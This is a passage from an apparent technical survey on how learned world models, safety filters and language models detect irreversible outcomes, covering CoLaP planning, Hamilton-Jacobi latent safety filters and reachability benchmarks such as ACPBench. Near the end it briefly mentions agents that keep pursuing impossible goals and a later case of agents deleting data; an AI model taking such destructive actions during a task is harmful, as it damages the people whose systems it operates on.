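Predicting the fall wouldn't be enough if the planner kept its old score, because a fallen agent five steps from the goal can look closer to the goal picture than a safe agent that has just started the detour. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) describes the same problem, in which closeness in the latent space can make unattainable states look promising.

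Replacing distance with travel time seems the obvious remedy, but it fails if the measure is symmetric, meaning that it assigns the same time to a trip and to the trip back. Call the agent's state on the ice z, its state after the fall z′ and the goal g. Falling takes one step, so d(z, z′) is at most 1. By symmetry, d(z′, z) is also at most 1. A direct trip can't take longer than a trip with a stop on the way (the triangle inequality), so

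d(z′, g) ≤ d(z′, z) + d(z, g) ≤ 1 + d(z, g)

The fall therefore adds at most one step to the estimated time to the goal, although the agent will never arrive.

A fall can worsen a plan's total score somewhat more, because the agent also wastes the imagined steps after it. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the total penalty is at most three times the planning horizon, or 15 steps for a planner that looks five steps ahead. Even with that maximum penalty, the crossing would score 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 17.5 and still beat the detour.

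Kobanda and Radji (2026), in *Intrinsic-Energy Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Induce Quasimetric Spaces*, give a shorter and more general argument. If a finite cost means that one state is reachable from another, then a cost that is the same in both directions cannot represent an irreversible step, because the return would have the same finite cost.

### Learning that nothing leads back

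CoLaP uses a *quasimetric*, a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but can differ between the two directions. A network computes it from two sets of numbers, f and h:

d(z, z′) = ‖f(z) − f(z′)‖ + max_i [h_i(z) − h_i(z′)]₊

The bracket with the plus sign keeps positive differences and sets negative ones to 0. If h is 0 on the ice and 49 after the fall, and the symmetric part is 1, then falling takes 1 step and getting out takes 50.

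This h resembles the single number that Rahaman and colleagues used to learn the arrow of time. Their number couldn't represent two different vases breaking, but CoLaP has 64 such numbers and takes the largest difference. One number can rise when the left vase breaks and another when the right one does, so each broken state can be far from the other.

The training method comes from *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023). The method pushes randomly chosen pairs of states as far apart as possible while keeping consecutive recorded states at most 1 apart. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects connected by several chains. The links can't stretch, so the objects stop when the shortest chain is taut, and the distance between them is the length of that chain. The recordings of the ice contain a chain of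 states leading into the fall but none leading out, so nothing limits the return distance, and it grows to a cap, which Chowdhury and colleagues set at 50 steps.

The network learns this without failure labels. Like the methods that learn irreversibility from temporal order, it can treat a change as irreversible just because the recorded agents didn't undo it. But it can join parts of different recordings into one route, so it can recognize a way back even if no single agent took all of it.

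The same chains make the distance an underestimate when outcomes depend on chance. Some recorded agents crossed the ice, so the distance from the near side to the goal is 10 steps, not the true average of 30. Wang, Torralba and colleagues derived their method for deterministic worlds, where the two numbers are the same. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) presents a method that learns optimal behaviour from records even when outcomes are random. CoLaP keeps the underestimated distance and accounts for chance by predicting several possible futures.

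### Sampled futures and branching plans

A small added network, the sampler, takes LeWorldModel's prediction and some random noise and shifts the prediction towards one possible outcome. Its training loss is the energy score:

L = E‖z̃ − z‖ − ½ E‖z̃ − z̃′‖

Here z̃ and z̃′ are two samples for the same moment, and z is what happened. The second term rewards samples for differing from each other. In the ice example, always predicting the midpoint scores 0.5, while samples that are 0 half the time and 1 half the time score 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The model now scores best by reproducing both outcomes at their true rates.

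For each plan, CoLaP samples eight futures. It counts the steps each one spends before reaching the goal, adds the estimated time still needed at the end, and averages the eight totals. If the agent falls in four of them, the crossing scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (5 + 50) = 32.5, and the planner chooses the detour. A hazard more than five steps away lies outside the sampled futures, where the planner relies on the optimistic distance. The agent replans every two steps, so this does no harm as long as it can still turn back when the hazard comes within range.

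The sampler was trained with help that a robot outside a simulator would lack. Moments when a random outcome can occur are rare in the records, so the researchers used the simulator's logged positions to find them and made them half of the training data. Because they selected these moments by position rather than by outcome, the learned probabilities stay correct, unlike those of a predictor trained with extra weight on endings. But the selection required someone to know where the hazards were, so the claim that CoLaP learns about irreversible outcomes from ordinary data alone is more accurate for the distance than for the sampler.

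CoLaP can also plan to look before it acts. Suppose two doors each lead to the goal in 10 steps, but one, chosen at random, is locked, and trying it first adds 8 steps. Guessing takes 14 steps on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked takes 2 steps, for a total of 12. A planner with one fixed action sequence never checks, because the sequence can't depend on what the switch shows. CoLaP gives each plan an alternative continuation, sorts the sampled futures into two groups by what the agent would observe after one or two steps, and uses the better continuation for each group. This can't help in the ice example, because the agent observes no warning before the fall.

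### Nine tasks

Chowdhury and colleagues tested ten methods on nine simulated tasks, with 50 episodes for each of four random seeds. Seven of the tasks contain an irreversible hazard. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the original planner, a policy that imitates the recorded actions, and CoLaP each reached the goal.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Imitation | CoLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice patch | 75.0 | 40.5 | 99.5 |
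| Two doors, one with a cracked floor | 39.0 | 42.5 | 83.5 |
| Robot arm, thin danger zone | 60.5 | 47.0 | 92.0 |
| Robot arm, wide danger zone | 57.0 | 53.0 | 90.5 |
| Pushing a block, which can fall into a pit | 37.5 | 42.0 | 13.5 |
| Pushing a block, where the pusher can fall | 46.0 | 65.5 | 50.5 |
| Carrying a cube over a table with a hole | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.5 |
| Random pushes, nothing irreversible | 93.5 | 46.5 | 100.0 |
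| Locked door | 0.0 | 6.0 | 71.0 |
| Average | 45.4 | 40.9 | 66.8 |

Part of the 21-point lead over LeWorldModel comes from the locked-door task, where nothing is irreversible. On the seven hazard tasks alone, the lead is 16.4 points (61.4% against LeWorldModel's 45.0%).

An ablation on the first four tasks in the table tested how much each part of CoLaP contributes. On these tasks, a planner with a single predicted future almost always succeeds when the hazard is switched off, so nearly all its failures come from the hazard. With none of CoLaP's parts, success averaged 55.4%. Adding only the sampler raised it to 61.9%, and adding only the time-to-goal raised it to 67.9%. Adding both raised it to 88.9%, a gain of 33.5 points, compared with 19 for the two separate gains combined. The sampler adds little by itself because a planner that scores outcomes by distance barely uses the prediction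 of a fall. Branching added another 2.5 points.

The time-to-goal might have helped only because LeWorldModel's distance is a poor guide even without hazards. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found that this distance stops rising beyond a certain separation and then falls, so moving away from a distant goal can improve a plan's score. Replacing only the score with a learned travel time raised success on distant goals from 26% to 98%, although the test used one environment and one training run per model. Yu (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, raised average success on four benchmarks from 32.7% to 63.0% with a similar replacement.

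Another comparison in the CoLaP experiments is evidence against this explanation. With the same eight futures and no branching, the asymmetric time-to-goal averaged 88.9%, a symmetric one 61.1%, and LeWorldModel's own distance 61.9%. On these tasks, measuring time to the goal helped only when the measure could represent that a change was irreversible.

With 32 futures instead of eight, the gap narrowed, with the asymmetric version at 80.0% and the symmetric version at 59.2%. The symmetric version was slightly ahead on the task with the cracked floor. More futures made the asymmetric planner worse, which is odd because the theory behind it assumes an unlimited number. More search was not a substitute for the sampler. On four hazard tasks, giving the single-future planner at least 20 times as many candidate plans raised its average only from 59.6% to 61.8%.

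### Where the repair failed

On the task where a block can fall into a pit, CoLaP succeeded in 13.5% of episodes and the original planner in 37.5%. The safe route first takes the pusher away from its goal position, and a planner that plans only five steps ahead rarely completes it. The original planner pushes the block straight across and sometimes succeeds by luck.

The pit explains little of CoLaP's poor result. With the hazard switched off, a planner using the learned time-to-goal and one predicted future solved only 19.5% of these tasks, fewer than the original planner solved with the pit in place. The learned time was probably a worse guide than plain distance, though the two planners also differed in how long they searched and how often they replanned. Singh found a similar pattern using LeWorldModel's published weights, where planning with a learned travel time reached 34% of distant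 goals and planning with a simple estimate of position reached 70%.

Imitation beat CoLaP on all three manipulation tasks and was the best of the ten methods on the two with a pit. In the cube task, the arm fills most of the image and the latent state barely changes when the cube moves. The planner drops the cube and matches the arm's position to the goal picture. Changing how the planner scores futures would not fix this, because the latent state holds too little information about the cube.

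Success rates also don't distinguish falling from failing to finish, which matters for safety. When only the pusher could fall, the single-future planner failed in 64% of episodes but fell in only 24%. In the other failed episodes, it didn't finish. Expected time doesn't distinguish these failures either, because an agent that falls uses up the whole episode, as does one that waits at the edge of the pit until time runs out. An agent trained on expected time therefore has no reason to prefer waiting to falling, even though waiting is harmless.

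The hazards were also unusually severe. The arm broke in 21.6% of the 15,000 episodes recorded for the wide danger zone. When the researchers lowered the risk of a typical crossing from 50% to 25% without retraining, CoLaP's advantage on the ice over a planner that predicts a single future shrank from 22 points to 7.5, mainly because the simpler planner fell less often.

Eight samples are too few to detect a rare disaster reliably. If a plan has a 1% chance of ending in a fall, none of the eight sampled futures will include the fall 92% of the time. Even perfect sampling would help little, because a 1% chance of losing 50 steps adds only half a step to the score. CoLaP would still choose the risky plan to save a single step. Avoiding such a plan requires a higher cap or a separate rule against failure, such as the safety value functions in the next case.

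## Latent safety filters: computing a robot's point of no return

A car is heading for a wall at 10 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 100/10 = 10 m, so the point of no return is 10 m from the wall. At 8 m the car hasn't hit anything yet, but a crash is certain, and full braking only lowers the impact speed to about 4.5 m/s.

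*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a method from control theory for computing this boundary. It treats failure separately from the task, whereas for CoLaP a fall counted only as lost time. The designer supplies a *failure margin* ℓ(s), which is negative if the state s is a failure. For the car, the margin is the distance to the wall, counted as negative beyond it. The *safety value* V(s) is the lowest margin the car will reach from s if it takes the best possible actions.

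For a car driving at a wall, the best action is full braking, so the value V is the distance to the wall (the margin) minus the stopping distance. If the car needs 10 m to stop, its value is 2 when it is 12 m from the wall. At 8 m the margin is still positive, but the value is −2 because the car needs two more metres than it has. A positive margin with a negative value means the car is past the point of no return but has not yet failed.

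Most systems have no such simple formula, but the safety value always satisfies a recursive equation:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. The lowest margin from now on is the smaller of the current margin and the lowest margin after the best next action. If the car is 12 m from the wall and each step lasts one second, braking leaves it 4.5 m away at 5 m/s. It then needs 2.5 m to stop, so the value there is 2. Coasting leaves it 2 m away at 10 m/s, with a value of −8. The higher value is 2, which is lower than the current margin of 12, so V is 2.

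A safety filter applies the same calculation to actions proposed by a driver or a learned policy. It predicts the next state and allows the action if that state's value is above a threshold ε. Otherwise, it uses the action with the highest value instead. With a threshold of 1, it would override coasting at 12 m but allow it at 25 m, where the next state has a value of 5. Exploration methods based on returning home would keep the robot from going through the one-way door in the corridor, but this filter would let it through because it can avoid failure on the other side.

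### What discounting does to the boundary

A parked car stays in the same state, so its equation is V = min(ℓ, V), which any number up to ℓ satisfies. To get a unique answer, programs that learn V by reinforcement learning usually add a discount factor γ:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

The discount leaves V = ℓ as the only solution for the parked car, but it can also move the point of no return. Suppose the margin is −1 in the corridor's pit and 1 everywhere on a longer slope above it. A robot n steps from the pit then has a value of 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ at 0.9, the value is −0.06 six steps away and +0.04 seven steps away, so a filter with a threshold of 0 would classify the robot as safe at seven steps, even though it is certain to fall. With γ at 0.9999, this error appears only when the robot is nearly 7,000 steps from the pit.

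The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore describes the discounted equation as a good approximation. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted equation that leaves the boundary unchanged.

### Learning the boundary from images

An engineer can write down the margin and the dynamics for a car, but can hardly do so for candy sliding out of an open bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) learns both from recordings. A world model provides the dynamics, and a classifier trained on images labelled as safe or failed provides the margin. A reinforcement learning program then learns the safety value and a fallback policy inside the world model's rollouts. People label only visible failures,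 and the program computes which earlier states lead to them. If the world model is stochastic, the equation averages the value over its predictions, which can hide a rare failure, much as LeWorldModel's averaged prediction did.

The first test used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must avoid a circular obstacle by steering alone. This problem is small enough to solve exactly on a grid. The learned filter, trained on images and headings from 2,000 random drives, wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Its fallback policy prevented a collision in 240 of the 250 starting states where one was avoidable. A filter with access to the true state and dynamics prevented a collision in 246.

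Nakamura and colleagues then removed all right turns from the training data. The new filter classified a state as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. The filter is too cautious when its model lacks an escape route, and too permissive when the model lacks a hazard, as in a later experiment.

In the second test, a simulated arm lifts a green block from between two red ones. The arm may push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected nothing until the red blocks had fallen at step 28. The safety value was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

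The arm's task policy was trained with DreamerV3 and penalized for toppling blocks, but it still toppled one in 36% of 50 runs. The filter reduced this to 20%, and the arm lifted the green block in all the remaining runs. The policy and the filter used the same world model, so some of the original failures came from how the policy balanced the penalty against the reward for lifting, rather than from missing information about the blocks.

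An alternative filter used the same world model and classifier but learned the discounted risk of a violation. With a risk threshold of 0.1, the arm still toppled blocks in 28% of runs. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced this to 22%, but the arm failed to finish in 70% of runs.

The hardware test used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The researchers recorded 1,300 trajectories, including 150 in which the arm spilled candy. They trained a deliberately weak task policy on demonstrations in which the arm lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled candy in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single Skittle. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

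The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours but didn't stop spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. With one of them, it intervened before any candy fell, but too late to prevent the spill. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognized the similar bags while the dynamics model, trained on little data, couldn't predict how a stiffer one moves.

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) extends the method to simulated walking. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) let a user define the failure set during operation with a picture of the outcome to avoid, so a robot that sweeps a table can keep a region clear in one job and fill it in the next. *AnySafe* calibrates how similar a state must be to the picture to count as a failure, but this calibration doesn't cover errors in the learned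 safety value.

### Futures outside the training data

A filter can only prevent failures that its world model predicts. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a car must stay out of a rectangular zone that no training drive entered. When an imagined drive enters the zone, the model predicts that the car jumps to a safe place, so the safety value learned from these imagined drives is too high.

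Their method, UNISafe, treats the unknown as a failure. Several small networks predict the next latent state, and their disagreement u measures how little the model knows about a step. The margin becomes

ℓ_new = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is now the highest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive scaling constant. A step with too much disagreement has a negative margin, just like a crash. The safety value therefore also becomes negative *before* the unknown region, at the last point where the robot can still avoid entering it.

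The networks have to evaluate the step because the predicted state can look familiar, as with the car that jumped to safety. In a test of the resulting safety values, a detector that used only the predicted state reached a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 94% for UNISafe.

UNISafe's advantage over the original filter depends on how many failures the training data contains. Seo and colleagues trained both filters on 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones, then started the car in 181 safe but difficult states. The car stayed safe from 82% of those states with UNISafe and 63% with the original filter. When they used 1,000 random drives instead of 50, the two filters classified states equally well.

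In a simulated task, an arm pulls the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the original filter and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe was also more cautious, overriding 38% of actions and leaving 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 7% and 1% for the original filter. On a real Jenga tower, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower still collapsed in 82% of replays with the original filter, but only 8% with UNISafe.

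Seo and colleagues set the acceptable disagreement using conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing thresholds from held-out data. They had no labelled examples of unknown steps, so they calibrated on familiar ones. The resulting threshold limits how often UNISafe mistakes a familiar step for an unknown one, but not how often it misses an unknown step.

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) had already treated unknown steps as a kind of ending. MOReL learns a policy from a fixed set of recordings. In its model, every unknown step leads to HALT, an absorbing state with a reward of −κ per step. Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in this model is approximately a lower bound on its value in the real environment.

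However, reward can compensate for ending up in HALT. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step for 70 steps and then enters HALT, with κ at 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. This plan has a value of about 1, so it beats a safe plan that earns nothing. UNISafe prevents this because its safety value is a minimum, which reward cannot raise.

Seo and colleagues also tested a policy trained with a softer safeguard, a reward penalty for uncertainty. It failed in 63% of runs on the block task. Adding UNISafe reduced the failure rate to 26%, though a third of the runs with UNISafe timed out.

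UNISafe's own halting rule stops the real robot and calls a person if even the fallback action would lead to an unfamiliar situation. This is sensible for an arm next to a Jenga tower, but it assumes that the robot can stop where it is, and the car 8 m from the wall cannot.

### Confident predictions that are wrong

Networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives and then added a slippery patch that made the car go 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement was no higher on the patch than elsewhere, so UNISafe didn't react, and the car hit an obstacle.

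Their filter compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. At every step, it measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new image. Recent errors set a radius q, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius of the next prediction ẑ:

V_cautious(ẑ) = min of V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

Suppose the braking car's position predictions have recently been off by up to 2 m. If the model predicts that the car will be 11 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the ordinary value is 1, but the lowest value within 2 m of that position is −1, so the filter brakes now. When predictions are accurate, the radius shrinks and the filter interferes less.

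In a simulated task, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The original filter intervened only after the vase had tilted past the point of no return. Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures under ordinary model errors. When they added timing errors and delayed images, UNISafe had fewer failures, but it classified so many states as unknown that the arm often stalled.

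They also ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images were delayed, the best of the other filters rescued half as many failing throws as theirs.

The method can respond only after an error has appeared. If the road turns icy only just before the wall, the car gets no warning in time. The method also doesn't correct the safety value. If ice halves the braking power, the stopping distance doubles to 20 m, but V is still based on 10 m.

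Cao and Bansal say they offer no formal safety guarantee. They prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but the limit is loose. With their hardware settings and a run of 100 steps, it is 62% of steps, and it holds with a probability of only 75%.

### Safe and doomed states with the same latent state

Suppose the car's encoder keeps the distance to the wall but drops the speed. At 8 m from the wall, a car going 5 m/s needs 2.5 m to stop, so its safety value is 5.5. A car going 10 m/s needs 10 m, so its value is −2. Both have the same latent state, so the filter has to treat them alike.

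*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates this failure on a real arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With only an ordinary camera, it failed in 17 of 20 trials because the images reveal little about temperature. When an infrared camera was added, it never failed. Training with infrared images also made the arm safer, though more cautious, when it used only the ordinary camera.

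An encoder with memory could recover the car's hidden speed from how its distance changes. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system where such recovery is impossible. The encoder drops a quantity that grows exponentially and never affects the part of the state it keeps. Two runs can then produce identical latent states and actions forever, while one stays safe and the other becomes arbitrarily unsafe. The model's predictions are exact in both runs, so Cao and Bansal's error would be zero, and no other monitor that uses only latent states and actions could tell the runs apart.

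Designers rarely know the true states, so they need a way to detect the problem from recordings. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) introduce a measure called the *overlap*. They label a recorded transition a hazard if its action causes a failure or leaves the robot in a state from which its backup policy can't prevent one, and safe otherwise. They then group transitions with similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard.

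The table shows 130 invented transitions in which the car coasts for one second and then brakes. One encoder keeps only the distance band, and the other also keeps the speed. The last two columns count the safe transitions that share a cell with a hazard.

| Distance | Speed | Safe | Hazards | Shared cell, distance only | Shared cell, distance and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 5 m/s | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
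| 25–30 m | 10 m/s | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15–25 m | 5 m/s | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 15–25 m | 10 m/s | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10–15 m | 5 m/s | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 10–15 m | 10 m/s | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Under 5 m | Either | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 30 | 50 | 10 |

The overlap is 50% without the speed and 10% with it. Mootz and colleagues prove that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe transitions to avoid accepting any recorded hazard, because refusing a hazard means refusing every safe transition in the same cell. The overlap depends on how finely the designer divides the cells, and a trained filter can make distinctions within a cell. It is therefore more useful for comparing encoders than for predicting an exact refusal rate.

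One experiment compared three encoders in a simulated maze where a ball has to avoid walls and a block. The block's position varies and is visible only in the camera image. Each filter was set to accept about 2% of hazards. The share of goals reached excludes episodes in which the block cut off the goal.

| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
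|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The world model's encoder received images of the block but didn't retain it. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the world model's latent state distinguished none of the pairs, while the filter on the separate encoder distinguished 86%. Adding safety labels to the world model's training raised its filter's result only from 0 to 10%. Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but it hit a wall in 37% of all episodes and the block in 11%. With the filter on the separate encoder, it hit a wall in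 6% and the block in 1%.

### What the 2% guarantee covers

The 2% level comes from conformal calibration. A classifier gives every action a danger score, and the filter refuses actions that score at or above a threshold. Mootz and colleagues scored 598 held-out hazards and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. If a new hazard comes from the same source as these, its score is equally likely to have any of the 599 possible ranks, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 11/599, or 1.8%.

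The guarantee holds for any encoder and any classifier, because a poor classifier only makes the filter block more of the safe actions. A filter that blocked every action would also satisfy the guarantee.

The 2% is an average over all hazards and over possible calibration sets, so a filter can meet it while missing one kind of hazard much more often. The filter on the world model's latent state missed 1.8% of hazards overall but 15.3% of those caused by the block. The guarantee also applies to each hazardous proposal separately. If misses were independent and occurred at a 2% rate, the filter would have about an even chance of missing at least one hazard when a planner proposed 35.

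The hazards used for calibration came from random actions, while a planner proposes actions that lead towards its goal. Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to planners for future work. The guarantee also assumes that the robot starts from a state where its backup policy still works. If the car is already 8 m from the wall, it will crash even if the filter refuses every proposed action.

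## Language models asked what can still be reached

Anyone can ask a language model in words whether a goal is still reachable or whether a step can be undone, which is not possible with a robot's latent state.

A language model can serve as a world model in two ways. One is to write out what happens next. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, define a language world model as a text generator f that predicts the next observation ô from the instructions c and all the observations o and actions a so far:

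ô_{t+1} = f(c, o_{≤t}, a_{≤t})

A language model can also hold information about the situation in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers look for this information with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations to predict a fact such as whether a door is open. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it.

### A question about a ferry

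*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 13 planning domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. The questions are generated from formal descriptions of the domains, so planning software can prove the answers. In one domain, a ferry carries cars one at a time and can sail between any two locations. For one question about the ferry, the model must pick which of four situations can still come about.

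| Situation | Reachable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry is at c9 and car c6 is at l2 | No | c9 is a car, not a location |
| The ferry is at l0 and also at l2 | No | The ferry can't be in two places |
| Car l2 is on the ferry and car c4 is at l0 | No | l2 is a location, not a car |
| The ferry is empty and car c5 is at l1 | Yes | The ferry can fetch c5 and unload it at l1 |

The last situation takes at most five actions: unload any other car, sail to c5, load it, sail to l1 and unload it.

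This question tests reachability but not irreversibility. The ferry can undo everything it does, and the three impossible situations were impossible from the start. Two other domains contain permanent steps. In FloorTile, robots paint floor tiles and can't stand on a painted one, so a robot can cut off its own route. In Goldminer, a robot arm that picks up a bomb can't put it back. The main scores combine all 13 domains, so they don't show how well models handle steps like these.

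### Why "never" is harder to show than "possible"

One sequence of actions is enough to show that a situation is reachable, but showing that it is unreachable requires an argument that covers every sequence. The ferry domain has 1,000 states with three cars and five locations, few enough for a program to list, but 200 billion with ten cars and ten locations.

In the worst case, finding a sequence is also extremely hard, because even the shortest one can be very long. But Kokel and colleagues can easily produce examples of reachable situations by carrying out some actions and recording the result. They use three kinds of proof to show that a situation is unreachable. The first uses facts that never change; for example, c9 will never become a location. The second uses facts that exclude each other; for example, the ferry can't be in two positions at once. The third uses the *delete relaxation*,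 a simplified world in which actions add facts but never remove any. Facts accumulate there until no action adds a new one. Any fact still missing then is also unreachable in the original world, because less is possible there.

The delete relaxation is fast but misses many impossibilities. In the relaxed ferry domain, the ferry remains at l0 after it sails to l2, so it can be in both places. For the same reason, the relaxation misses losses that happen during a plan. Suppose a robot has one coin and needs an item from each of two vending machines. In the relaxed domain it keeps the coin after paying, so both purchases look possible. If the robot has already spent the coin, the relaxation correctly rules out both. The relaxation can therefore detect some irreversible losses after they happen, but it can't show that a plan will cause one.

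*ACPBench Hard*, a later version by Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), removes the answer options. The model has to name a fact that can never become true from the current state, or answer "None" if there isn't one. Checking an answer can require solving a planning problem, because the benchmark stores only some of the correct answers. If the model names a different fact, the grading program runs a planner with that fact as its goal and marks the answer wrong if the planner succeeds.

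### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Language models from 2024 did well on reachability questions when they could choose from given answers, but much worse when they had to write their own. The table shows results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-preview. Action reachability questions ask whether an action can ever become possible, which requires several facts to be true at once.

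| Question | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability, yes or no | 79% | 87% | 50% |
| Reachability, four options | 77% | 86% | 25% |
| Reachability, open | 32% | 66% | – |
| Action reachability, yes or no | 58% | 73% | 50% |
| Action reachability, open | 1% | 12% | – |

Of o1-preview's 16 correct answers to the open action questions, nine were "None" and four depended on the fact that a block can't be stacked on itself. The open tests limited answers to 1,000 tokens (word pieces), which may have lowered the score of a model that reasons at length.

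*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters on *ACPBench Hard*. Two separate abilities explained the pattern of right and wrong answers better than one. Checking individual actions and their effects improved greatly with model size and step-by-step reasoning. Working out what is reachable overall hardly improved with either. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B found the first faulty step in a plan 93% of the time but answered only 57% of reachability questions and 7% of action-reachability questions correctly.

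When the researchers gave this model a complete, verified list of what was reachable, its score on reachability rose to 70%. A list altered to support a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 23 points compared with no list. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, it scored only 35%, mostly because its programs described the problem incorrectly. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can read such a list but can't produce one. This doesn't explain its low score on the action questions, which rose only to 10% even with the full list.

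They did not test the leading proprietary models, which have done better on related tasks. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on pictures of 28 mazes with no route to the exit. Without reasoning, the model wrongly reported a route in 25 of them, and with a medium amount of reasoning it did so in six. Reasoning may help more here because a small maze can be searched completely in text. But the search needs an accurate map, and Claude models in the same test misplaced walls when they converted the picture to a grid, then searched the wrong maze.

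*BANGLAPLAN* (2026) contains planning problems in Bangla, 25.6% of which have no solution. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 98.7% of all problems correctly. Even if all its errors were on unsolvable problems, it would have recognized about 95% of those. The task is to determine whether any plan satisfies a set of constraints, which is related to reachability but not the same, so the result doesn't show how the newest models would do on *ACPBench Hard*.

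An agent carrying out a task faces a further difficulty, because nobody asks it whether the goal is reachable. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave agents ten unsolvable tasks among solvable ones. The agents recognized that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts, and 13 of those came from a single task in which no gripper could pick up a ball. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts. At least some of the agents used GPT-4o, so the rates probably understate what current models can do.

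When the agents, acting step by step, failed to notice that a task was impossible, about nine in ten attempts ended with an action whose preconditions weren't met. In a formal planning task, such an action has no effect. On a real computer, an agent that keeps trying to reach an impossible goal could do damage (a later case covers agents that deleted data).

### Predicting an ending in words

The Qwen Team trained its world models on more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, web browsers and Android phones. Each recording lists actions and the observations that followed, with no equivalent of DreamerV3's continuation flag and no field that marks a step as irreversible. The models can represent an ending only through the text they predict, such as a message that a program has closed.

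Many irreversible steps are not visible in the next observation. A terminal command that permanently deletes a folder normally prints nothing, so a model can predict the next screen perfectly without representing the loss. If the model has missed the deletion, the error appears only when a later command needs the folder. A test would therefore have to continue the rollout past the deletion and try to open the folder.

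*AgentWorldBench*, the team's own test, grades predicted observations against real ones on five dimensions. A grade for a whole observation can hide a mistake about an ending, because a long terminal transcript may be correct except for the line reporting that the program crashed. Gao and colleagues scored endings separately in their text game, which showed that their model predicted endings less reliably than observations in general.

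A developer can also tell the Qwen models which failure to simulate. In one example, the model is told that a computer has 2 GB of free disk space and must simulate an installation that downloads normally and then fails for lack of space. The team recommends simulation for professional fields where people can't practise on the real system because operations are irreversible. In those fields, a developer would also have the fewest real outcomes to check the simulator against.

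### Reading validity and state from activations

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write plans for stacking blocks and delivering packages. They trained probes to predict whether a candidate next action was valid, meaning that its preconditions held. Probes on the middle and later layers were almost perfectly accurate.

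Probes for facts about the current situation identified perfectly whether the robot arm was empty but often failed to identify which block was on top of which.

The researchers also checked whether the model's output probabilities ranked every valid next action above every invalid one. The result depended heavily on the plans used in training.

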